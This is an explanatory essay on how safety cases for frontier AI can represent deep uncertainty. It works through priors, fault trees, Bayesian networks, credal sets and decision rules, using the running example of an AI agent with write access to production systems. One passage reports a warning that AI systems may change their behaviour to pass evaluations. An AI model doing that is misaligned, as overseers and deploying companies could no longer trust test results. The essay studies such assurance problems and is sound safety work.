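# Representing deep uncertainty in safety cases for advanced AI

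## Safety cases and the problem of deep uncertainty

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and oil platforms, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or license one. Since 2024, AI companies and governments have also taken an interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. But much of the information that a safety case for an AI system needs is unknown, and people disagree about how to represent that uncertainty in the argument.

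A safety case argues for a top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example claim that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two sub-claims support it: the system would give no real help to attackers who use conventional methods, and it poses no risk of novel attacks. Each sub-claim needs evidence, which may be test results, mathematical models, expert judgement or records of how the developer worked. The remaining part of a safety case is the operating context, which covers who can use the system, which safeguards are in place, and how long the argument holds before somebody has to redo it.

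Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, require the top claim to be about an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. A claim that the developer ran the best available tests does not qualify. They also place the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. They sketch a possible numerical objective, under which a system poses unacceptable risk if it has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody can check a probability that low by waiting and counting such events, so the safety case has to rely mostly on argument.

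### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces their spread to other industries, mostly after disasters. Railways adopted them after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham accident, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and finally high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The spread reflected a change in how regulators worked. They used to prescribe how to build something and check that the builder had complied. In the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the builder, who knows the system better, has to argue that the design meets it.

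That division of labour is the main reason for using safety cases for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues point out that the technology changes too fast for good detailed rules, that the companies have much of the expertise, and that only a few well-funded companies would have to bear the cost. They also expect some benefit from writing the safety case itself, since a step-by-step argument is easier to criticise than a collection of test results.

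Companies have begun to adopt safety cases. Google DeepMind (2025) requires a corporate governance body to approve the safety case for a model with critical capabilities before its general release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules, including the lack of agreed risk thresholds and of safety evidence before release.

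The arguments in a safety case usually take one of four forms: the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm (inability), safeguards prevent it from causing such harm (control), it could cause such harm but reliably does not (trustworthiness), or other AI systems have assessed it as safe (deference).

Some researchers in safety assurance, the older field, are critical of how safety cases have been adopted for AI. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries they came from, and that they can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod found. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan more sharply criticise what they call alignment safety cases, meaning those that AI safety researchers and frontier developers have written. In the assurance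 tradition, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Alignment safety cases, they argue, are mostly written after development and justify release on the ground that the developer looked for problems and found none. They contrast this with aerospace, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout the process, and the absence of crashes in testing is a small part of the argument. A case without that history risks becoming "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They add that the AI work borrows its authority from the record of safety cases in other fields, and loses that authority if it does not also adopt their methods.

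The complaint seems right about emphasis but a little too harsh on the doctrine. Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document that a developer should start during development and revise after release, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss this briefly. OpenAI's guidelines, which concern training runs, are a step in the direction the critics want. But the critique also implies a limit on any method for handling uncertainty, because better calculations on test results cannot make up for a case that omits how the developer built the system.

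### Risk and confidence

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. If the severity is fixed, risk depends only on the probability. For software that acts when called upon, the usual measure is the probability of failure per demand, which is the chance that the system fails seriously on one task or request.

A safety case might claim that a piece of software fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The claim allows some risk of failure, which people often confuse with doubt about whether the claim is true. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, distinguish uncertainty in the world, where nobody can foresee which demands will trigger a failure, from uncertainty in the assessment, where assumptions may be false and evidence weak. More supporting evidence should raise confidence in the claim, but it will hardly ever remove all doubt.

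Barrett and colleagues give the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can add that they are 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather, and it would still make sense if the forecast itself were a probability.

The distinction matters because a developer can trade one quantity for the other. "This system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that few people could be very confident in. "The chance of damage above a stated sum is no more than 1%" is weaker and easier to support. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, raise the same ambiguity about assurance work in general. Extra work might justify a lower failure probability, or it might justify more confidence in the probability already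 claimed, and a reader who knows only that the developer did more work cannot tell which. British regulation has long had the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A study of computers in the nuclear industry recommended a companion principle, that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable (ACARP), but nobody had adopted it when Bloomfield and colleagues wrote.

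The two quantities are distinct but interact. Suppose an assessor thinks the most likely failure probability is 0.003. The true figure cannot be below zero but could easily be ten times higher than expected, so doubt mainly extends the range of plausible values upwards. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled this with a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail. With a narrow spread, the average failure probability was 0.004. With a wide spread, which left about 67% confidence that the true figure was below 0.01, the average rose to 0.01, although the most likely value was still 0.003. They also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety function. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it failed less than once in 100 demands, yet their judgements implied an average of one failure in 100. Low confidence therefore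 raises the expected failure probability, and a safety case that reports only the most likely figure will understate it.

Confidence in a conclusion also falls as the argument for it gains more components that must all hold. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven such components and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They doubt that anyone could reach such levels when the components are judgements about the future. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and form a single line of argument, and they note that several different lines of argument for the same claim might give more confidence.

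### Chance, ignorance and what nobody has thought of

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates them with an example. Someone about to roll a six-sided die has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and wants to know the chance of rolling a star.

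There are at least three defensible answers. One face certainly has a star, so the chance is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two faces certainly do not, so the chance could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, a third of which have stars, the answer is 1/3. Turning the die over would remove the uncertainty about the hidden faces, which is epistemic, but no amount of study would remove the uncertainty about the roll, which is aleatoric.

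Unlike the other two figures, the 1/3 depends on an assumption about the hidden faces. If *k* of them have stars, the chance of a star is (1 + *k*)/6, and *k* can be anything from 0 to 3. Two people who have seen the same three faces can expect different values of *k*. Someone who expects the hidden faces to match the visible ones expects *k* to be 1 and gets 1/3. Someone who thinks each hidden face is as likely to have a star as not expects *k* to be 1.5 and gets about 0.42.

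Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from chance, because new kinds of catastrophe have no past cases to count. Cyber intrusions, by contrast, are common enough to analyze statistically. An AI agent that repeats similar tasks thousands of times falls between the two, because its many outcomes can be counted but there is still considerable doubt about what the counts mean.

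Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. The die example does not quite meet this definition, because everybody agrees that the die's six faces are equally likely to land upwards. It would if some of the onlookers suspected that the die was loaded and had no agreed way of saying how heavily. Unknown unknowns are possibilities missing from the analysis because nobody has thought of them. Even the seemingly cautious range from 1/6 to 4/6 assumes that this is an ordinary die and that the person rolling it will not swap it for another.

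### Four methods and one agent

Four ways of representing uncertainty are candidates for use in a safety case.

- With a single probability distribution, the analyst assigns probabilities to everything uncertain, including the failure rate itself, and revises them as evidence comes in. The result is one figure, such as the expected probability of failure on the next task.
- With a credal set, the analyst keeps a whole set of probability distributions, all of them compatible with the evidence. The result is a range, from the smallest probability that any member of the set gives to an event (the lower probability) to the largest (the upper probability).
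- With info-gap robustness, the analyst starts from a best estimate, the nominal estimate, and works out how wrong it could be before the decision no longer meets its requirement. The result is the size of that error, with no probability attached to it.
- With a worst-case set bound, the analyst states a set of possibilities and proves a limit on harm that holds for every one of them. Probabilities play no part inside the set.

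Suppose a company wants to deploy an AI agent with write access to its production systems, the live computers and databases that its customers depend on. The company counts any task that causes an outage as a serious failure, and will tolerate at most one in 10,000 tasks. It has run the agent on 10,000 test tasks, chosen to represent the real work, without a serious failure. The safety case cannot use an inability argument, because anything with write access can cause an outage, so it has to rest on how the agent behaves.

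A limit this precise is a simplifying assumption. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, lists considerations for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable but gives no number. The assumed evidence is also generous, because the record has to be complete, with no failed runs left out. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building and challenging assurance arguments, specifies "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

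Even so, a clean record, which a safe agent would probably produce, could also come from a somewhat unsafe one. If each task independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent exactly at the limit, with *p* at 1 in 10,000, would complete 10,000 tasks without a failure about 37% of the time. An agent three times worse than the limit would do so about 5% of the time.

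That calculation covers only chance and ignorance about *p*. A deeper uncertainty is whether *p* is the same in the live systems as in the tests. Real tasks may drift from the test set, and Buhl and colleagues warn that AI systems may come to change their behaviour to pass evaluations, though reasonable people disagree about how much weight to give this for any particular agent. There may also be ways of causing an outage that nobody at the company has imagined, which the test designers could not have deliberately covered. The objection from Feakins and colleagues also applies, because the whole case is a test record from a finished system.

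For each of the four methods the question is the same: does this evidence justify deploying the agent?

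## Estimating risk with a single probability distribution

Safety engineers have worked with single probability distributions for decades, and most attempts to put numbers on AI risk do the same.

### The case for one distribution

The best-known argument for the approach is based on betting. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently proposed treating a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose an engineer prices tickets on "the agent causes an outage this year" and "the agent causes no outage this year" at 60 cents each. A bookmaker can sell the engineer both for $1.20. Exactly one pays out, so the engineer loses 20 cents whatever the agent does. If the two prices add up to less than $1, the bookmaker can buy both tickets and also make a sure profit. A set of bets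 that loses money in every outcome is called a Dutch book. Only prices that obey the laws of probability, called coherent prices, rule it out. A similar argument, in which the bookmaker bets both before and after the evidence arrives, supports updating by Bayes' rule.

This argument assumes that the engineer will name one price and both buy and sell at it, but someone who knows very little might reasonably prefer to do neither. Coherence is also a weak requirement, since an engineer who is certain, without any evidence, that the agent is safe is still coherent.

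A practical advantage of using a single distribution is that it gives a clear decision rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. An option's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If an agent saves $20 per task and an outage costs $100,000, deploying the agent saves money on average whenever the expected failure rate is below 2 in 10,000 tasks.

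A probability also allows comparison with other risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 aircraft-years. It adds that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast of a "significant" rise.

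Finally, the same calculation covers both chance and ignorance. Some engineers oppose assigning probabilities to design faults because they think it wastes effort and tempts people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that the dispute is about which practices make accidents rarer, and that probability is the natural way to argue about that. If the calculation shows little ground for confidence before deployment, they consider that a benefit of the method. This is a good reply to people who refuse to quantify risk, but it does not show that a single distribution is enough.

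### What a clean test record supports

The company in the running example has run 10,000 tests without a serious failure, and its limit is one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, the distribution before the tests, at each failure rate *p* by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no serious failures in *n* tests, which removes nearly all the weight from high failure rates.

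The algebra is easy if the prior is a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each failure adds 1 to *a*, and each clean test adds 1 to *b*. After *n* clean tests and no failures, the expected failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), which is also the probability of failure on the next task.

The uniform prior (*a* = *b* = 1) makes every failure rate equally likely and gives an expected rate of 1/10,002. The Jeffreys prior (*a* = *b* = ½), another standard default, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives an expected rate of 0.5/10,001.

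| After 10,000 clean tests | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rate | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3.0 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 |
| Probability that the agent meets the limit | 63% | 84% |
| Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in the limit | about 30,000 | about 19,200 |

If the company uses the expected rate, the agent passes comfortably under the Jeffreys prior and barely under the uniform one. With 9,997 clean tests instead of 10,000, it would have failed under the uniform prior. If the company wants 95% confidence that the agent meets the limit, the agent fails under both priors. Under the cost rule above, with its break-even point of 2 in 10,000, it passes under both. The verdict therefore depends on the prior, and at least as much on which statistic the company takes from the distribution.

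Neither prior is neutral here, although statisticians offer both to express ignorance. Before any tests, the uniform prior puts the probability that the agent meets the limit at 1 in 10,000, and the Jeffreys prior puts it at about 1 in 160. A company that has run similar agents for years has evidence that neither prior reflects, and a defender of the method would tell it to build a prior from that experience. This is probably the right advice, but a regulator then has to trust a prior that the company chose.

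An expected rate near the limit also leaves a substantial risk of an outage over many tasks. With the uniform prior, the chance that the next 10,000 tasks will pass without one is 10,001/20,001, or about 50%.

### The limits of testing

The 30,000 tests in the table come from a rule of thumb. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below *p*, a company needs about 3/*p* tests with no failures, because (1 − *p*) raised to the power 3/*p* is about 0.05. Running that many tests is practical for the agent, but much lower failure rates would require too many.

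Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed the requirement that aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They did not think it excessive, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of thumb, confirming that aircraft meet the requirement through testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years.

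Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. Testing had by then lasted 22 times the estimated mean in the first case and about 70 times in the second. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can give confidence that it has not. Developers who retrain an AI agent after a failure face the same difficulty, because the old test record may not apply to the new version.

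*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability* also considered good engineering practice and redundant designs, and concluded that no combination of evidence could validate the most extreme requirements for complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but recognises that this testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

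In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper proposed a fixed ceiling on demonstrable reliability. Later writers have often credited the paper with one, usually a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. The reliability a company can show depends on the system and on how much evidence the company can collect, and cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. With tests that long, the main doubts are about other things, such as whether the test set-up and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. The company with the agent is probably in this position, because running another 20,000 tests is likely to be easier than showing that they resemble the live work and that the automatic grader would detect an outage.

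### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Where direct testing falls short, analysts can use probabilistic risk assessment. They split an accident into events that are easier to study, give each a probability, and combine the probabilities. The two classic tools for this are fault trees and event trees. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use them on a large scale.

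To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the accident and asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. The analyst joins these events with logic gates. An AND gate requires all of its inputs to occur, and an OR gate requires only one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent can cause an outage in two ways. It can issue a destructive command that an approval check misses, or flood a database with requests that a rate limiter fails to stop. Destructive commands occur on 1 task in 1,000, and the check misses 1 in 20 of them. Floods occur on 1 task in 500, and the limiter misses 1 in 100. Multiplying the probabilities at each AND gate gives 0.5 outages per 10,000 tasks from destructive commands and 0.2 from floods. The OR gate combines probabilities *A* and *B* as 1 − (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*), which is almost the same as adding them when they are this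 small. The tree therefore gives about 0.7 outages per 10,000 tasks, which is within the limit.

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard. In a million tasks, the agent would issue 1,000 destructive commands, and the approval check would stop 950. The remaining 50 would cause 45 brief outages and 5 long ones if an automatic restore ended 90% of outages within a minute. Analysts use event trees when the same initiating event can lead to harms of very different severity.

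These calculations treat each safeguard as failing independently of the event it guards against. That is often wrong, and a Bayesian network can represent the dependence. In this diagram, each node is a variable, and each arrow points from one variable to another that it influences. A table for each node gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

Suppose 1 task in 100 is unfamiliar to the agent, and add a node for this with arrows to both the agent's behaviour and the approval check. On unfamiliar tasks the agent issues a destructive command 1 time in 20, and the check misses half of them. On familiar tasks the figures are 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 22. The overall averages are still about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, as in the fault tree, but the agent and the check now tend to fail together:

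(1/100 × 1/20 × 1/2) + (99/100 × 1/2,000 × 1/22) ≈ 2.7 in 10,000

That is more than five times the fault tree's figure for the same route, and well over the limit.

The analyst can also reason from effects to causes. After an outage of this kind, the probability that the task was unfamiliar rises from 1% to about 92%. The analyst can add test results to the network. An agent with a failure rate of 2.7 in 10,000 would have had only about a 7% chance of completing 10,000 tests without a failure, so this record should lower the estimate.

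### Risk models for AI

Fault trees work well for a power grid because engineers know the generators, lines and breakers and have failure rates for each. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that a neural network does not divide into such components, and that an AI system can discover ways to fail that nobody included in the tree. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

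In place of a parts list, their method gives assessors a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has the means to act on, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessors work through this to find hazards, then trace causal chains forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms. For the probability of a harmful scenario, the method multiplies three terms:

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

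Assessors place likelihoods in order-of-magnitude bands because more precise figures would require a record of past accidents. This caution seems right, but it sacrifices some of the clear guidance that was the reason for using a single distribution. For example, a band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would have the agent's risk limit as its upper end, and the test record is not enough to show whether the agent's risk is above or below that limit.

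The AI risk organisation SaferAI has gone further towards full distributions. In December 2025 it published the general methodology by Murray, Barrett and colleagues and nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the models. Each estimates yearly damage as the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers used a public catalogue of attackers' techniques to break the probability of success into steps. They first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from incident data and expert review. As a small check, they included three false probabilities among the twelve they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

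Next they asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve security tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value was in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, language models produced the estimates instead of experts.

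The researchers fitted a beta distribution to each probability. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, they used a PERT distribution, a relative of the beta defined by a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m*, and a highest value *b*. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If damage is most likely to be $2 million but could range from $1 million to $15 million, the mean is $4 million. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew one value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and combined the values.

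The best AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates for an AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks were significantly higher, and a year later they are probably more relevant. No single factor drove the increase across scenarios.

The two exceptions, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, show how much the mean can depend on the shape of a distribution. In the language models' estimates, current tools slightly hindered these skilled attackers. The estimates also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the most likely value does not change. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than the language models', sometimes more than ten times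 as large.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They hope that publishing figures will help experts pinpoint where they disagree. The models leave out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people. The models also probably understate damage that comes mainly from rare disasters, because the experts estimated averages. The general methodology includes a "leak" term for routes to harm that a model omits, but sets it to zero.

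*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when risk becomes intolerable. It argues that most companies' thresholds describe what a model can do and leave out how likely harm is. The proposed networks end in a node with states such as low, medium, high and intolerable. In the paper's phishing example, one node represents the growth in AI-enabled phishing. It has four possible states and might depend on how available the tools are and how well defenders detect the messages. Analysts would update the network as evaluations and incident reports came in, and could use it to estimate which advance in capability would bring risk closest to the threshold.

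They prefer such networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data. But Monte Carlo simulation can also be run on Bayesian networks using expert estimates, as SaferAI's researchers did with their models.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has drawbacks. Somebody has to supply new evidence and review the network's structure regularly, and publishers of the industry reports it uses may exaggerate threats to sell products. Society has to decide what level of risk is "intolerable", since no network can determine that.

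*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats models of this kind as one type of evidence in a safety case, and asks for transparent assumptions, calibration against real data, and an analysis of how sensitive the result is to each input. The AI models are weakest on calibration. SaferAI's researchers published their assumptions and measured how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty, but there is hardly any data on real damage from AI to compare the results with.

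### Confidence in the argument

Every estimate so far holds only if the argument around it is sound. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, which assesses logic and probability separately, to study confidence in the argument itself. Reviewers first check the reasoning and look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it challenges and every claim that rests on that claim count as unsupported, and any probabilities assigned to them are meaningless. Once reviewers have refuted the defeaters or accepted them as residual doubts, analysts assign probabilities to the lowest-level claims and use one of two rules to calculate the probabilities of the claims above them.

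The product rule multiplies the confidence in each of the *n* components:

P(claim) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, each of them 1 minus a confidence, and subtracts the total from 1:

P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − Pₙ)]

Barrett and colleagues applied both the product rule and the sum-of-doubts rule to the claim that, within seven days, a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline. The claim has seven components, made up of three judgements from evidence and four assumptions that the evidence and reasoning hold. With illustrative confidences between 60% and 90% in each component, the product rule gives an overall confidence of about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. The two rules nearly agree when confidence is high. For 95% overall confidence, each component needs 99.29%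 under the sum-of-doubts rule (5% of doubt shared equally among seven) and 99.27% under the product rule.

Both rules treat every component as necessary, so adding an uncertain claim lowers the overall confidence, and a more thorough safety case tends to score worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts correct for this by hand, but the corrections are subjective. Separate lines of argument help more. Two independent arguments for the same claim, each with 90% confidence and each sufficient alone, give 99% confidence together. If both rely on the same test set, and there is a 5% chance that the test set is unsound, the figure falls to about 94%. Assurance 2.0's developers advise using these calculations mainly for less critical systems.

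Barrett and colleagues also list independence among the assumptions of both rules, but only the product rule requires it. The chance that at least one of several things is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, however they are connected. With seven components at 99.3% confidence each, overall confidence is therefore at least 95.1%, and it could be as high as 99.3% if all the doubts come from one shared cause. An analyst who does not know how the doubts are connected has to guess to report a single figure.

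The same problem arises when the company adds doubt about its tests to its estimate of the agent's failure rate. Suppose it is 95% confident that the tests represent the live work, and thinks that the agent would fail on 1 task in 1,000 if they do not. With the Jeffreys prior, the expected number of failures per 10,000 tasks is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10, or just under 1, and the agent still passes. With the uniform prior it is about 1.45, and the agent fails. If the company assumes 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the agent fails under both priors. More clean tests would shrink the first term but not the second, because tests that do not resemble the live work provide no information about it. The company must choose a figure for the second term, but it has almost no evidence for choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 500.

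## Reasoning with a set of probability distributions

A company that cannot justify choosing a single figure can use the whole range in its calculation. Suppose the company allows any failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 on live work that the tests do not resemble, allows both default priors, and keeps its 5% doubt about the tests. The expected number of failures per 10,000 tasks then ranges from just under 1 to 1.95 (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20). The limit of 1 falls inside this range, so the company cannot tell from the evidence whether the agent meets it.

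If the company can only say that its doubt about the tests is between 1% and 10%, the range widens to between 0.6 and 2.9 in 10,000. This range includes the looser cost rule's break-even point of 2 in 10,000, so even that rule gives no clear answer.

### The case against a single number

The best-known defenders of this approach are the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley. They hold that evidence can be too thin to support any one probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view before arguing against it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A probability of 54% that the next object will be toothpaste seems no better supported than 18% or 91%. A faster computer would not help, because the evidence itself is too unspecific. Levi called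 a definite number in such cases "unwarranted and arbitrary".

Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Someone who has watched a fair coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses will give heads a probability of ½. Someone who knows nothing about a different coin may also say ½, because they have no reason to favour either side. The two people report the same number despite having very different amounts of evidence. With sets of distributions, the probability of heads is exactly ½ for the fair coin but takes every value from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin.

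The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a reply from defenders of single distributions, who say that the weight of evidence shows in how much a probability changes with new data. One more toss will hardly change the probability for the familiar coin but will change it a lot for the unknown one. Carr (2019) argues that precise probabilities, together with uncertainty about which of them the evidence supports, can serve the same purpose as imprecise ones. A safety case could therefore report the whole distribution over the failure rate, but that distribution still depends on a prior. After 10,000 clean tests, the two default priors gave probabilities of 63% and 84% that the agent meets its limit, and a reader who sees only one of these figures will think the company knows more than it does.

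Ranges also arise when analysts know some probabilities exactly but not how the events are connected. If they know only the probabilities of *A* and *B*, then

max(0, P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1) ≤ P(*A* and *B*) ≤ min(P(*A*), P(*B*))

In the agent's fault tree, a destructive command occurred on 1 task in 1,000 and the approval check failed 1 time in 20. From those averages alone, the two could coincide on anywhere from 0 to 10 tasks in 10,000. The fault tree gave 0.5 in 10,000 and the Bayesian network gave 2.7, but each figure relied on an assumption about dependence that cannot be derived from the averages. The full range requires no such assumption, but it is too wide to be much use.

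### Credal sets and how they learn

A credal set, the set of distributions compatible with the evidence, is usually convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions it also contains every weighted average of them. The upper probability of an event, the largest that any member gives it, is always 1 minus the lower probability that the event does not happen. In the example of the half-hidden die, the lower and upper probabilities of a star are 1/6 and 4/6. (Lohn's names for them, Belief and Plausibility, come from the related theory of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer.)

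Walley interpreted these numbers as prices. The lower probability is the most an engineer would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. They do not trade at prices between the two. This drops the Dutch book argument's assumption that an engineer must name one price for both buying and selling. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that people who accept only the bets that look favourable under their credal set cannot end up with a sure loss.

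To update a credal set, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and collects the results. Members that gave the evidence a probability of zero drop out. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the agent is either good, with 0.5 failures per 10,000 tasks, or poor, with 3. The company can say only that the probability of a poor agent is between 10% and 60%. A good agent completes 10,000 tests without a failure about 61% of the time, and a poor one about 5% of the time. For a member that starts at 60%, the updated probability of a poor agent is

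(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.61) ≈ 11%

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a poor agent before the tests | 10% | 60% |
| Probability of a poor agent after 10,000 clean tests | 0.9% | 11% |
| Expected failures per 10,000 tasks before the tests | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Expected failures per 10,000 tasks after the tests | 0.52 | 0.77 |

Before the tests, the expected rate is within the limit under some distributions in the set and above it under others. Afterwards it is below 1 under all of them, so the company can make that claim without choosing a single prior. The claim still depends on the assumption that the tests resemble the live work, which kept the limit inside the range of expected rates at the start.

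### Three decision rules

When every option has a range of expected payoffs, the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected payoff no longer determines a choice. Schervish and colleagues compare three replacements, all of which reduce to the ordinary rule when the set of distributions has only one member.

- Gamma-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest.
- Maximality rejects an option only if some other single option has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.
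- E-admissibility (the E stands for expectation) keeps an option only if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set.

They give a set of payoffs for which the three rules all give different results. To apply this example to the agent, suppose a less confident company puts the probability that live tasks resemble the tests between 25% and 75%. The company can deploy the agent as it is, retrain it for unfamiliar tasks, which makes it worse at familiar ones, or have a person approve every change. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

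| | Deploy as it is | Retrain | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if live tasks resemble the tests | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Payoff if they do not | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Range of expected payoff | 25 to 75 | 25 to 75 | 40 |
| Gamma-maximin | reject | reject | choose |
| Maximality | keep | keep | keep |
| E-admissibility | keep | keep | reject |

Human approval is the only plan that gamma-maximin accepts, because its lowest expected payoff is the highest of the three. It is also the only plan that E-admissibility rejects, because under each distribution either deploying or retraining has an expected payoff of at least 50. Maximality accepts it, because neither of the other plans has a higher expected payoff under every distribution.

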